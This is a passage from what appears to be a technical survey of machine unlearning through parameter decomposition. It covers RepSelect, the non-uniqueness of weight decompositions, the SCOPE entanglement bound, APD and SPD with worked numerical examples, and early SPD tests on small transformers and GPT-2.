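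How much of the weights can be removed without harm depends on the activations of real models. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) measured this in Llama 3.1 8B, with dangerous biology as the forget set and ordinary web text from the same domain as the retain set. The 50 directions, out of thousands, along which the forget activations vary most account for 36.4% of the variance of the retain activations. When the researchers translated these directions into vocabulary, they got words such as "virus" and "RNA" and very common ones such as "the". Directions with little variance responded to much narrower content, such as a particular strain of virus.

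Sondej and colleagues conclude that edits should avoid the top directions, and their method, which does so, kept MMLU accuracy within 1–2% of the original. They argue, mostly from the content of the low-variance directions, that these are more specific to the forget set. The variances alone don't support this, since the forget activations' variance is about 4 times the retain activations' in the top directions and only about 1.3 times in the bottom ones. However, a term that reads along a "virus" direction is likely to damage ordinary biology, while one that reads along a narrow direction, such as a strain name, might do very little damage.

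### The weights alone do not fix the split

Since a matrix can be split into rank-one terms in many ways, the four numbers in W don't reveal the two labelled ones. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025), a tutorial for neuroscientists, gives the general reason. Put the write vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix U, and the read vectors as the columns of V, so that W = UVᵀ. Then for any invertible matrix L,

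(UL)(VL⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = U L L⁻¹ Vᵀ = UVᵀ

where L⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of L. Some choices of L only rescale or reorder the same terms, but most give new terms with the same sum.

The standard way to choose one decomposition is singular value decomposition (SVD), which requires the read vectors to be at right angles to one another, and the write vectors too. For this W, it gives one term that reads along (1, 0) and writes (3, 3), and another that reads along (0, 1) and writes (−1, 1). SVD can't return the labelled terms because their write vectors, (1, 2) and (2, 1), aren't at right angles. The terms it does return are useless for unlearning here. Removing the first changes the forget output to (−0.5, 0.5) and the retain output to (0.5, −0.5). Removing the second makes both outputs (1.5, 1.5), so no later layer can respond differently to the two inputs.

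SVD also gives too few terms when features are in superposition because, as Braun and colleagues point out, it finds at most as many terms as the rank of the matrix. In the toy network that compresses five features into two dimensions, the first weight matrix has rank two, but its natural description has five terms, each mapping one input to one corner of the pentagon. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) therefore allows more rank-one terms than the matrix's rank, which makes the correct decomposition possible but also allows many more incorrect ones.

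The choice has to be based on how the network uses its weights on data. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes a network's parameters as a single vector with no obvious division into parts, but notes that no input seems to use all of them. For a given input, some weights act only on directions orthogonal to the activations, and others feed a ReLU that outputs zero. We can therefore prefer decompositions in which each input needs only a few terms. In the worked example, each of the two original inputs needs only one of the labelled terms, but both terms of the SVD. Versions of parameter decomposition differ mainly in the training losses they use to implement this preference.

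The data must also include more than the forget set. Suppose that someone fits a single term to the forget input alone, with the write vector (1, 2) and the read vector (1 + k, 1 − k). For every value of k, this term reads exactly 1 from (0.5, 0.5), so it explains the forget output perfectly, and removing it gives (0, 0). But it reads k from the retain input, so removing it leaves

(2, 1) − k(1, 2)

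With k = 1, the retain output becomes (1, −1). Only k = 0 is harmless, and the forget data give no reason to choose it. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* describes the same problem more generally. Components fitted to a narrow set of inputs are arbitrary in the directions those inputs never reach, so ablating them has unpredictable effects on other inputs.

Even with suitable data, some ambiguity remains. If a mechanism has rank two or more, and every input that uses it needs all of it, the data determine only the sum of its rank-one pieces. The individual pieces have no meaning on their own, so one should remove all of them or none. Conversely, several mechanisms may add up to a rank-one matrix and look like a single term.

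### Shared mechanisms and permanent deletions

If the forget and retain sets use the same mechanism, and their activations at a matrix have the same direction, any term that responds to one also responds to the other in proportion. The guarantees above have the same limit. When the forget activations lie entirely within the directions that the retain activations use, the method of Wang, Liu and colleagues can't change them. In the analysis by Zhou and colleagues, no first step is safe if the forget gradient is a combination of retain gradients.

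A second limit is that a decomposition can explain a network correctly on every input and still contain no term that is safe to delete. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey judge how much a term is needed separately for each input, so a term can be unnecessary on one input and essential on another. If the neuron ReLU(y₂ − 1.2) comes next, for example, the forget term is needed on the earlier input (0.65, −0.35), and an accurate decomposition would keep it for that input. A permanent deletion would remove the term for every input, including this one.

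### The entanglement frontier

*SCOPE* (Cai, Kim et al., 2026) proves a formal version of this second limit for image and voice classifiers. Such a classifier turns its input into a feature vector z and gives class c the score w_c · z, where w_c is a fixed vector for that class. Suppose we want to erase several classes by applying the same linear map to z for every input. *SCOPE* calls the smallest possible damage to the other classes the entanglement frontier.

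They define deletion to mean that no linear classifier trained on the edited features can distinguish the forget classes from one another better than chance. They assume that each class's features follow a normal distribution, and that these distributions differ only in their averages. The map must then give zero along every direction in which the averages of the forget classes differ. With two forget classes there is only one such direction, the unit vector d.

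The cost is the average squared change in the scores of the retain classes, on retain inputs. Erasing d changes the score of retain class r by (w_r · d)(d · z), which is the rule from the worked example, with d as the read vector. Cai and colleagues further assume that retain inputs have an average squared amount of 1 along every direction and that different directions are uncorrelated. The smallest possible cost for two forget classes is then

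Σ (w_r · d)²

where the sum runs over the retain classes. With more forget classes, the theorem adds up the same quantity over a set of perpendicular directions that span the differences. The minimum is zero only if no retain class's score depends on any of those directions.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that retain inputs overlap equally with every possible read vector, which excludes the case that made the worked example succeed. Cai and colleagues also give a more general version, in which the retain inputs have an average squared amount s along d, uncorrelated with the other directions. The minimum for two forget classes is then s times the sum above. This minimum shrinks towards zero as s does, even if the retain scores depend heavily on d.

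The theorem is not useful for forgetting a single class, because there are no differences between classes to erase, so the minimum is zero. Its notion of deletion is also weak, since forget classes that can't be told apart from one another may still be recognisable as a group.

In practice, the harm was far from zero. In all five datasets that Cai and colleagues tested, the directions that separate the forget classes lay almost entirely within the space that the retain scores depend on. The predicted harm closely matched the measured harm (R² between 0.93 and 1.00), although real features don't satisfy the assumptions exactly.

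The bound no longer applies if the erasure can depend on the input. Cai and colleagues add a gate that erases the directions mainly when the classifier's own scores favour a forget class. On a voice dataset with ten speakers to forget, they trained a new linear classifier on the edited features. It recognised none of the forgotten speakers with or without the gate, but the gate raised its accuracy on the others from 80.9% to 92.4%. However, the gate is an extra step when the model runs, so it has the same weakness as clamping.

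The bound applies only to weight edits whose overall effect on the final features is a fixed linear map. Deleting a term from an early layer of a language model generally has a nonlinear effect, because it is followed by ReLUs or similar functions, which can block the change on some inputs and pass it on for others, as the red neuron did. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a harmless permanent deletion there, and only testing the model itself can show whether one exists.

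## Attribution-based parameter decomposition

In January 2025, Braun and colleagues proposed attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which learns to split a network's weights into parts based on how the network uses them on data. APD works only on toy networks, but later versions built on it. Bushnaq and colleagues, who decomposed a whole language model in 2026, credit APD and its first successor with most of the core ideas behind their method.

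### Mechanisms as vectors

APD joins all the weights of a network into one long vector, θ*. A parameter component is another vector of the same length, so it can span multiple neurons, attention heads and layers. A component for the fact that the sky is blue would have nonzero entries for all the weights involved, in any layer, and zeros everywhere else. Changing the weights along this component should affect only the answers that use the fact.

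A neuron-by-neuron description of a network is perfectly accurate, but it is long and full of polysemantic pieces. Braun and colleagues look for the shortest description instead, and set three aims:

- faithfulness: the components add up to the original weights
- minimality: each input needs as few components as possible
- simplicity: each component has as low a rank as possible, added up over all its weight matrices

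Dropping any of these aims allows a useless solution. Without simplicity, the whole network could count as a single component. Without minimality, every individual weight could be a component. Without faithfulness, one could train a new small network for each task and ignore the original.

A decomposition can meet all three aims on paper and still reveal nothing. Suppose that someone trains 99 unrelated expert networks, one for each task that the original can do, and defines a last component as

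P₁₀₀ = θ* − (P₁ + … + P₉₉)

The sum is exactly right, and each input needs only one expert. To exclude such cases, Braun and colleagues also require that ablating the unneeded components in any combination, wholly or partly, leaves the output unchanged. The experts fail this test because an expert combined with half of P₁₀₀ is no longer a working network. This stricter property, called mechanistic faithfulness, is the one that matters for unlearning, because deleting one component leaves all the others in place and the network has to keep working with that combination. With 100 components there are far too many combinations to check, and APD only approximates the condition.

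### When two mechanisms become one component

The search for a short description also determines how finely APD should divide a network. If there are C components in total, it takes log₂C bits to name one of them. Braun and colleagues add α bits for each unit of rank, so the ideal description of one input costs

Σ (log₂C + α · rank of P_c)

where the sum runs over the components that the input needs.

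With 128 components, naming one takes 7 bits. Suppose α is also 7. If an input needs two rank-one pieces, they take 28 bits to describe as separate components and 21 bits as one component of rank two. If it needs only one of them, the description takes 14 bits with separate components and still takes 21 with the merged one. Merging therefore gives the shorter description on average when more than half of the inputs that use either piece use both. So a forget mechanism and a retain mechanism that usually occur together in the data may end up in the same component. A higher α makes merging less likely.

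In *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Filan raised a similar case with Sharkey, who helped develop APD. A car's steering wheel and speedometer are both in use whenever the car moves, so APD might treat them as one mechanism. Sharkey agreed that the data must include cases that distinguish one mechanism from another. Such cases may not exist for some networks. Sharkey suspects that a network trained only on modular addition uses all its mechanisms on every input, and accepts that APD would then return the whole network as a single component.

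### One training step

APD starts from random components and adjusts them step by step. The faithfulness loss compares their sum with the original weights:

L_faithfulness = Σᵢ (θ*ᵢ − Σ_c P_c,ᵢ)²

where i runs over all the weights.

APD then runs the network on an input x and estimates how much each component matters there. It takes the gradient of every output f_o with respect to every weight and computes the attribution

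A_c(x) = √( (1/d) Σ_o ( Σᵢ (∂f_o/∂θᵢ) P_c,ᵢ )² )

where d is the number of outputs. The inner sum estimates how much output o would change if one removed the component, and the rest of the formula averages over the outputs.

APD keeps the k components with the highest attributions, adds them up to get a much sparser set of weights κ(x), and runs the network a second time with these weights only. The minimality loss is the distance between the two outputs:

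L_minimality = D( f(x|θ*), f(x|κ(x)) )

where D can be the mean squared error or the KL divergence. Training on this loss makes the chosen components better at reproducing the output, so they tend to receive higher attributions on similar inputs later. In practice k is an average over a batch of inputs and need not be a whole number. In some experiments, Braun and colleagues also train the second run to match some of the hidden activations, because different computations can produce the same output.

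The previous section's matrix, with rows (3, −1) and (3, 1), illustrates this loss. The labelled terms and the SVD terms each add up to the matrix, so both sets have a faithfulness loss of zero. With k = 1 and the forget input (0.5, 0.5), the forget term has an attribution of about 1.58 and the retain term has zero. APD therefore keeps the forget term, which outputs (1, 2), the same as the full matrix, so the loss is zero. The SVD terms have attributions of 1.5 and 0.5. The larger one alone outputs (1.5, 1.5), which gives a mean squared error of 0.25. The error is the same on the retain input, so training would favour the labelled terms.

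The simplicity loss should penalise rank, but rank jumps between whole numbers and has no useful gradient. APD replaces it with a Schatten norm, which is calculated from singular values λ (the sizes of the terms in an SVD):

L_simplicity = Σ_c Σ_l Σ_m |λ_c,l,m|ᵖ

Here c runs over the chosen components, l over the weight matrices and m over the singular values of each. With p = 0.9, one singular value of 1 costs 1, while two of 0.5 cost about 1.07, so concentrating the weights in one direction is slightly cheaper. The total loss is

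L = L_faithfulness + β L_minimality + α L_simplicity

where the constants α and β set the balance between the three aims.

### Separating features in superposition

Braun and colleagues tested APD on toy networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. The first was Elhage and colleagues' network, which compresses five features into two dimensions. It computes ReLU(WᵀWx + b), and its natural mechanisms are the five columns of W, one for each feature. All five write to the same two hidden coordinates, so this is a small example of mechanisms that share neurons. Braun and colleagues also tested a larger version, with 40 features in 10 dimensions.

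APD recovered the directions of the columns almost exactly. The average cosine similarity between a column and its best match was 0.998 in the small network and 0.996 in the larger one, where 1 is a perfect match. The matching columns were too short, with on average 89% of the correct length in the small network and 94% in the larger one. Braun and colleagues call this shrinkage and suspect that it comes from a conflict between the minimality and simplicity losses.

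Shrinkage matters more for deletion than for interpretation. The components add up to W, so whatever one component lacks must be in the others. In the small network, deleting the component for one feature would leave roughly a tenth of that feature's column behind.

### Separating functions that share neurons

The second test used the network that has to compute x + ReLU(x) for 100 inputs with 50 neurons. A fixed random embedding gives each input its own direction in a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions, and each input is nonzero only 1% of the time. Braun and colleagues decomposed only the MLP's weights. They started with 130 components because some become permanently inactive during training.

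The expected decomposition had 100 components, one for each function. To identify the neurons used for each input, Braun and colleagues multiplied the strength of each neuron's connection from that input by the strength of its connection to the matching output. For each input, APD found a component that relied on the same shared neurons as the original network.

They then tested whether the components worked independently by running the network with a random half of them ablated. The output changed only slightly when the components for the active inputs were kept, but the error rose sharply when they were ablated. This is fairly direct evidence that one can remove some functions and keep others that run through the same neurons. The separation was imperfect because some components also helped compute the output for a second input, so ablating them harmed both.

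Much of this depended on k. About one input is active at a time, but Braun and colleagues set k to 1.28 rather than 1 to allow for examples with more active inputs. The extra capacity led APD to divide some functions between several components. With k = 1, fewer functions were divided, but more components computed two functions in full. When k is too high, deleting one component to unlearn a function leaves part of that function in place, and when k is too low, the deletion also removes another function.

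A third network split the 50 neurons into two layers of 25. APD again found components for single functions, and these used neurons in both layers, as the sky-is-blue example requires. But more components computed two functions than in the single-layer network. Restricting each component to rank one within each layer almost completely solved this problem and the opposite one, where a single function is split between components.

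### Does the toy network compute in superposition?

Braun and colleagues assumed that the network with 50 neurons computes 100 functions. They were unsure whether it exploited the sparsity of its inputs to do so, as computation in superposition requires, and chose the name "compressed computation" to leave this open. Five months later a forum post, *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025), argued that the network's advantage comes from something other than input sparsity. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) developed the argument in a paper with the same title.

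The argument begins with the random embedding W_E. Its 100 directions are not exactly at right angles, so the residual stream carries a little of each input into the outputs for the others. The stream contributes W_EᵀW_E x instead of x, and the MLP has to supply the difference:

x + ReLU(x) − W_EᵀW_E x = ReLU(x) + Mx, with M = I − W_EᵀW_E

where I is the identity matrix. The MLP therefore has a second task, which is to approximate the mixing matrix M.

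Without mixing, a network that computes 50 functions perfectly and ignores the other 50 has an average loss of 0.0833 per function. The trained network has a lower loss. This had looked like a sign of computation in superposition, but the advantage very likely comes from the mixing matrix M. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the advantage on sparse inputs disappeared. Up to a point, a larger M gave a lower loss. When they continued training a network without M after training it with M, it went straight back to the 50-function loss. The neurons also read and wrote mostly within the 50 directions that matter most in M. Bhagat and colleagues could not fully explain how the network works.

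APD still separated components that share neurons, because the trained network uses combinations of neurons for each input. But Braun and colleagues checked APD's result against a decomposition with one component per ReLU function, and that decomposition is less clearly correct if training shaped the weights largely to fit M, which mixes the inputs.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, repaired the test by removing the residual connection, which makes M zero, and training on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. (Heimersheim also co-wrote both the APD paper and the criticism.) For example, suppose one model has errors of 0 and 1 on two outputs, and another has errors of 0.7 on both. Their squared errors add up to 1 and 0.98, which are nearly equal. Their fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.48,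 so the new loss strongly favours computing every output roughly over computing half of them perfectly.

With squared error, the new network computed only half the functions. With the fourth power, it computed all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 28 times lower than that of the solution that computes only half. Each function used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 functions, so deleting one neuron would damage about 11 functions. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one input's activations onto the neurons of another, the strongest output was always the one for the second input, which shows that the set of neurons identifies the function.

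Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, saw a similar effect of the loss function in small networks they trained. They measured how much features interfere with one another under the best possible linear readout. Interference was 19 to 32 times the theoretical minimum after training with squared error, and almost exactly at the minimum after training with the fourth power of the error.

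The repaired network is a better test for parameter decomposition because its mechanisms actually share neurons and researchers know roughly how it works. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim intend to use it this way, but they do not test APD in their paper.

### Why APD does not scale

Each component can have as many weights as the network. The MLP in the compressed-computation experiment has 100,000 weights, so 130 full components have 13 million. For a model with a billion weights, 10,000 full components would contain ten trillion. In the worst case, the resources needed grow with the square of the number of weights in the network. Braun and colleagues expected more efficient versions to be possible, because theories of computation in superposition suggest that most mechanisms have low rank or occupy only a few layers.

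The settings are also hard to choose. The weight on the simplicity loss ranged from 0.7 to 20 across the experiments with trained networks, and Braun and colleagues often needed extensive tuning to find the right solution. Sharkey told Filan that they chose k by searching for values that gave the known mechanisms. This is not possible for a language model, because nobody knows its mechanisms in advance.

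The attributions can also be badly wrong, because a gradient describes only the effect of small changes, and removing a component is a large one. Suppose an attention head attends to two tokens with scores of 10 and 0, and one component supplies the whole score of 10. The first token gets 99.995% of the attention. By the gradient estimate, removing the component would lower this by about 0.05 percentage points. But both scores would then be zero, and the tokens would get 50% each. APD could therefore leave out a component that the head depends on entirely.

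APD worked imperfectly even on a network that Braun and colleagues built by hand, in which four functions each have ten neurons of their own. The best of many runs mostly separated the four functions but put some weights in the wrong components. Sharkey blames the gradient attributions. Braun and colleagues suggest that handmade weights may be harder to decompose than trained ones, and that the simplicity loss may be at fault. That loss sums rank over layers, so it can penalize a mechanism that spans several layers more than an equivalent one in a single layer, even though APD is meant to find facts scattered through a network.

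Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey later called APD impractical because of the computation it requires and its sensitivity to hyperparameters. Their successor method, stochastic parameter decomposition, learns how much each piece matters instead of estimating it from gradients.

### Unlearning as a possible use

Braun and colleagues suggest that the approach could be used for unlearning if researchers can overcome these problems. Because components are already vectors in weight space, researchers could subtract the right one directly once they found it. Braun and colleagues also suggest monitoring a model for unusual mechanisms, and studying how networks memorise and generalise. Sharkey speculated to Filan that a single component might correspond to a single memorised example, which would be very convenient for unlearning.

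The paper has no unlearning experiment. The closest test is the one in which half of the components were missing. That is harsher in one respect than a deletion, which would normally remove far fewer components. But the test used a toy network whose inputs are independent and have one function each. Facts in a language model overlap in meaning and often appear in the same text, and by the description-length argument, separate mechanisms may merge under those conditions.

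## Stochastic parameter decomposition

In June 2025, five months after APD, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey released stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD). Like APD, it seeks parts that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed for each input. Each part in SPD is a rank-one piece of a single weight matrix, whereas each part in APD was a vector covering all of the network's parameters. SPD estimates how much each part matters on a given input with small trained networks rather than gradients. Instead of keeping only the top k parts, it scales the unneeded ones down by random amounts and trains the parts so that the output stays the same.

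### Subcomponents and causal importance

SPD writes each weight matrix as a sum

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

in which every product is a subcomponent, with read vector V_c and write vector U_c. The compressed-computation network has two matrices of 50,000 weights, and one subcomponent of either takes 1,050 numbers. A hundred subcomponents for each matrix therefore take 210,000 numbers, where APD's 130 full components took 13 million.

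The causal importance g_c(x) of a subcomponent is the share of it, between 0 and 1, that must remain on input x to keep the output unchanged. At 0, one can remove some or all of the subcomponent without changing the output. At 0.95, one can scale it down by at most 5%.

Measuring importance directly would mean trying every combination of ablations, so SPD trains a small network for each subcomponent to predict it. Each network usually has 16 hidden neurons. The network's only input is V_c · a, the amount the subcomponent reads from the activation vector a, and a final step clips the output to between 0 and 1.

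This takes little compute, but it ignores everything else in the network. In the earlier matrix with rows (3, −1) and (3, 1), the forget term reads along (1, 1). If the neuron ReLU(y₂ − 1.2) comes next, removing the forget term turns the neuron off on the input (0.65, −0.35) but makes no difference on (0.15, 0.15), where the neuron is already off. The forget term reads 0.3 from both inputs, so a function of V · a must give it the same importance on both, and it will probably count as needed on both. For deletion, this error is safer than counting the term as unneeded on both. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey expected that larger models would need importance functions with more information.

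### One training step

A training step starts with a normal run of the original network on a batch of inputs, which supplies the correct outputs and the activations. The small networks turn the activations into importances. For each subcomponent, SPD then draws a random number r_c, uniformly between 0 and 1, and computes a mask

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c

which always lies between g_c and 1. With an importance of 0.3 and a draw of 0.5, for example, the mask is 0.65. A subcomponent with importance 1 always keeps its full strength.

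Next, SPD rebuilds every matrix as

W′ = Σ_c m_c U_c V_cᵀ

and runs the network again with the rebuilt matrices. The reconstruction loss is the distance between the two outputs:

L_recon = D( f(x|W′), f(x|W) )

where D is the same kind of distance as in APD. One random draw per step was enough in the experiments. Because this loss is noisy when every matrix changes at once, SPD adds a second version, L_layerwise, which rebuilds one matrix at a time, leaves the others as they were, and averages the results.

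An importance of 1 for everything would satisfy both losses, so SPD also penalises importance:

L_importance = Σ_l Σ_c |g_c|ᵖ

where l runs over the matrices and p is a positive constant. The faithfulness loss is the same as in APD, except that it is an average over the weights instead of a sum. The total is

L = L_faithfulness + β₁ L_recon + β₂ L_layerwise + β₃ L_importance

Gradient descent then adjusts the read vectors, the write vectors and the small networks together. Since the masks depend on the importances, the gradient shows whether a higher importance would reduce the error. Even a subcomponent with importance 0 nearly always gets a mask above 0, so training can still correct it. In APD, a component outside the top k for a batch received no such signal from that batch.

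### Why the masks are random

It would be simpler to set each mask equal to g, which removes as much as the importances allow. But a false decomposition can pass that test. The matrix above is the sum of the forget term and the retain term. It is also the sum of these three terms:

- A reads along (0, 2) and writes (1, 2)
- B reads along (1, −1) and writes (2, 1)
- C reads along (1, −1) and writes (1, 2)

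B is the correct retain term. A is one of the many terms that fit the forget input but are wrong elsewhere, and C corrects A's error. On the forget input (0.5, 0.5), A outputs the right answer, (1, 2), and B and C output zero. On the retain input (0.5, −0.5), B outputs the right answer, (2, 1), while A outputs (−1, −2) and C outputs (1, 2), which cancel.

Suppose that the small networks wrongly give A and C an importance of 0 on the retain input. With masks equal to g, only B is left, so the output is (2, 1) and the loss is zero. But deleting A to unlearn the forget output would change the retain output to (3, 3).

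Random masks catch the error. If A gets a mask of 0.2 and C gets 0.9, the output is

(2, 1) − 0.2 (1, 2) + 0.9 (1, 2) = (2.7, 2.4)

and the mean squared error is about 1.2. Over all possible draws, it averages about 0.42. Training could remove this error by raising the importance of A and C to 1, but then the retain input would need three terms. The correct pair of terms has no error either and needs only one term per input, so its total loss is lower.

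Masks equal to g would also let the small networks do part of the computation, because their outputs would set exactly how much each subcomponent contributes. With random masks, those outputs set only a lower limit.

### What a low importance means for deletion

SPD aims for mechanistic faithfulness, which here means that the output stays roughly the same for every choice of the numbers r_c between 0 and 1. One such choice sets r_c to 0 for a single subcomponent and to 1 for all the others. If that subcomponent has an importance of 0 on the input, the rebuilt matrix is the original with the subcomponent deleted. So if the condition holds, one can permanently delete any subcomponent that has an importance of 0 on every retain example, and the outputs on those examples will stay roughly the same. A low average importance is not enough, because a few examples may still depend on the subcomponent.

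But training tests this condition only on random samples of the masks. With ten unneeded subcomponents, the chance that one draw puts the first mask below 0.1 and the other nine above 0.9 is one in ten billion. SPD therefore relies on random combinations to reveal problems that would also show up in a clean deletion. The 2026 version also searches for the most harmful combination.

High importance on the forget set doesn't guarantee that a deletion will work, either. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey point out that networks may be able to repair themselves when a part is missing. If either of two subcomponents is enough to produce an answer, at least one must have an importance above 0, because removing both destroys the answer. But deleting only one of them leaves the answer in place.

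### Grouping subcomponents into mechanisms

A subcomponent lies in a single matrix and has rank one, while a mechanism may span several layers and have a higher rank. A full parameter component is the sum of the subcomponents that are important on the same inputs. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey grouped the subcomponents by eye, since they knew the mechanisms of their toy networks.

In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues published an explicit procedure for grouping subcomponents, based on the description length from the APD paper. A subcomponent counts as active if its importance is above 0.01, and a group is active if any of its members is. The procedure evaluates each division into groups by adding up that description length over all tokens, with groups in place of components. It starts with every subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merges two groups, choosing at random among the few merges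 that give the lowest total description length, to avoid getting stuck. Once only one group is left, it goes back to the point where further merging stopped lowering the total.

The result depends on α, the number of bits charged for each unit of rank. Take two rank-one subcomponents that are active equally often, and let q be the probability that the second is active when the first is. Merging them lowers the cost if

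α < q / (1 − q) · log₂k / 2

With 10,000 groups and α = 1, merging two groups is worthwhile once q exceeds about 0.13. With α = 60, q must exceed 0.9. A low α can therefore cause a forget subcomponent to be merged with a retain subcomponent even if the two seldom occur together. Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the groups in their analysis because most subcomponents were interpretable on their own.

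### Results on toy networks

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey ran SPD on the toy networks from the APD paper and on some harder ones:

| Toy network | APD | SPD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | Columns have 89% of the correct length | 99% |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 94% | 101% |
| The same two networks with an identity matrix in the middle | Fails | Finds the features and the identity matrix |
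| 100 functions, 50 neurons in one layer | Splits both matrices by function | Splits only the input matrix by function |
| 102 functions, 51 neurons in three layers | Struggles with more than two layers | Splits the input matrices by function |

In the networks with superposed features, the subcomponents pointed in the right directions (a cosine similarity of 1.000) and had almost exactly the right lengths. Deleting one feature's subcomponent from the smaller network would therefore leave about 1% of that feature's column behind, compared with 10% for APD. SPD avoids most of this shrinkage because it penalises importances, which do not depend on the size of the weights. It also left 15 of the 20 subcomponents available for the smaller network's first matrix unused, with negligible size.

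The third test uses an identity matrix, which passes its input through unchanged, so all the features share one mechanism. In the two-dimensional version, SPD found two subcomponents that add up to the identity matrix, and nearly every input needed both. SPD did not divide the matrix by feature even when it had extra subcomponents available. This is the correct decomposition of a shared mechanism, because deleting either subcomponent would flatten the plane into a line and damage all five features.

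The compressed-computation network is the closest test of mechanisms that share neurons. SPD split its input matrix, which carries information from the residual stream to the 50 neurons, into 100 subcomponents. Each subcomponent served a single function and used the same neurons that the original network uses for that function. When only one input was active, only its subcomponent had high importance. Unlike SPD's subcomponents, some of APD's components also computed part of a second function.

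APD had split the output matrix, which carries the neurons' results back to the stream, into about 100 components. SPD instead found 50 subcomponents that were active together whichever input was present, so they amount to a single component of rank 50. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey think that APD was wrong here because of a badly chosen k. If they are right, each of the 100 functions has its own subcomponent in the input matrix, but they all share one component in the output matrix. One could still remove a function by deleting its input subcomponent, since its input would then no longer reach the neurons.

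When the neurons were spread over two or three layers, SPD again found a component for each function, made up of subcomponents in every layer's input matrix. The output matrices of all the layers together formed one large component. These results depended on the random starting point of training. In the two-layer network, the subcomponents also affected the neurons slightly more strongly than they should have, and Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey did not understand why.

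SPD still needs tuning. The weight β₃ on the importance loss ranged from 0.000005 to 0.003 across these networks. In the compressed-computation network, one input activated many subcomponents of the input matrix when β₃ was too low. When β₃ was too high, the output matrix split into about 100 pieces, much as in APD, but the importances also fell well below 1 and the reconstruction got worse. In a network whose mechanisms are unknown, importances that never reach 1 therefore suggest that β₃ is too high. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey also propose inserting a known mechanism, such as an identity matrix, into a language model and checking whether SPD recovers it.

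### How hard was the test?

A commenter on the online announcement by Bushnaq and colleagues argued that the compressed-computation result shows little. The 100 inputs have 100 linearly independent directions in a stream of 1,000 dimensions, so some set of read vectors can separate them perfectly. The inputs do have to share the 50 neurons, but SPD did not split the matrix that reads from those neurons. The commenter also pointed to the evidence that this network doesn't compute in superposition at all.

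One of the researchers replied that leaving the output matrix whole is probably correct. They argued that a network computing in superposition does best to apply one linear map to all the neurons, because reading out each function separately would add a lot of noise. But they conceded that the network was a weaker test than the researchers had hoped, and that no matrix in the paper's toy networks has more active subcomponents than its larger dimension. A preliminary decomposition of a tiny language model had produced many more than that.

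The objection limits what we can conclude about unlearning from this result. SPD separated functions that share neurons, but the inputs to those functions were easy to tell apart. In a language model, the activations for related facts overlap much more, and there may be no read vector that picks out just one of them.

### First tests on transformers

Christensen and Smith (2025) were the first to apply SPD to transformers, in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. A small network that receives only the current activation has to give a repeated word the same importance each time, even if only one occurrence matters for the answer. They therefore added a small attention layer that lets the importance depend on the other tokens and on position.

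They first decomposed a toy transformer with two single-head attention layers and no MLPs. Its input was a sequence of random tokens with a special marker somewhere in the middle and again at the end. The model had to predict the token that had followed the first marker. To do this, the first layer must record, at that token, that a marker came just before it. The second layer, at the final position, must then find that token and copy it. An attention head that copies in this way is called an induction head.

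SPD recovered both steps with 16 subcomponents. Five of the six matrices needed one each. The sixth, which carries the identity of the copied token, needed 11, about five of which were active at a time. Christensen and Smith attribute this to the vocabulary of 128 tokens, which a single direction cannot distinguish. The decomposed model's outputs were almost identical to the original's, but its internal computation matched less closely in the first layer, where its attention pattern differed from the original by a KL divergence of 0.385, compared with 0.002 in the second.

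Christensen and Smith then applied SPD to GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model, using just two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and the other about Tiger Woods playing golf. With so little data, a decomposition can build a new shortcut in the last layer that outputs the right word directly, instead of reproducing the model's actual computation. To make this harder, they replaced only a random subset of the layers at a time, so that no shortcut could rely on the rest of the decomposition being in place.

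Only 96 subcomponents were active on the two sentences. In the first MLP layer, two were specific to the Bryant sentence, one on part of his first name and one on his last name, and one was specific to "Woods". To test them, Christensen and Smith changed the original weights to

W − Σ (û · W v̂) û v̂ᵀ

where û and v̂ are the write and read vectors of a chosen subcomponent, scaled to length 1. This removes everything that W passes from v̂ to û, including any contribution from other subcomponents, so it is not quite the same as subtracting the subcomponent itself.

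The edit made the correct sport much less likely for the chosen athlete and had little effect on the other sentence. For Bryant, the edit worked best when it covered both names. Christensen and Smith also checked 100 simple facts written by GPT-5, such as where the Taj Mahal is, and found them largely unaffected. These results were the first sign that SPD can find a removable piece of factual knowledge in a real language model.

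The experiment is a weak test of unlearning. When asked for the most famous athlete in golf, the edited model still answered "Tiger Woods". Christensen and Smith see this as a sign that the model stores the two directions of a fact separately, but it also means that the edit left half of the fact in place. The 100 facts are also an easy retain set. The printed examples include a tennis player and a footballer, but no other golfers or basketball players, and nothing else about Bryant or Woods. Christensen and Smith did not report the effect on ordinary text or on rewordings of the two sentences, and they describe their evaluation as qualitative.

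They also did not test the decomposition against the worst combinations of ablations. Bushnaq and colleagues note that no application of SPD had done so by 2026. Two sentences are also far too narrow a set of inputs to establish what the components do on other text. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* addresses this problem with a second stream of general text.

Later results on larger models are mixed at best. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied SPD's 2026 successor to one matrix in each of three pretrained models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. Deleting the subcomponents that most affected a chosen feature damaged that feature no more selectively than deleting subcomponents at random. In the two larger models, the subcomponents also did no better or barely better than chance on a test of interpretability, so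 the training may have failed to find good subcomponents in the first place.

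## Adversarial parameter decomposition of a language model

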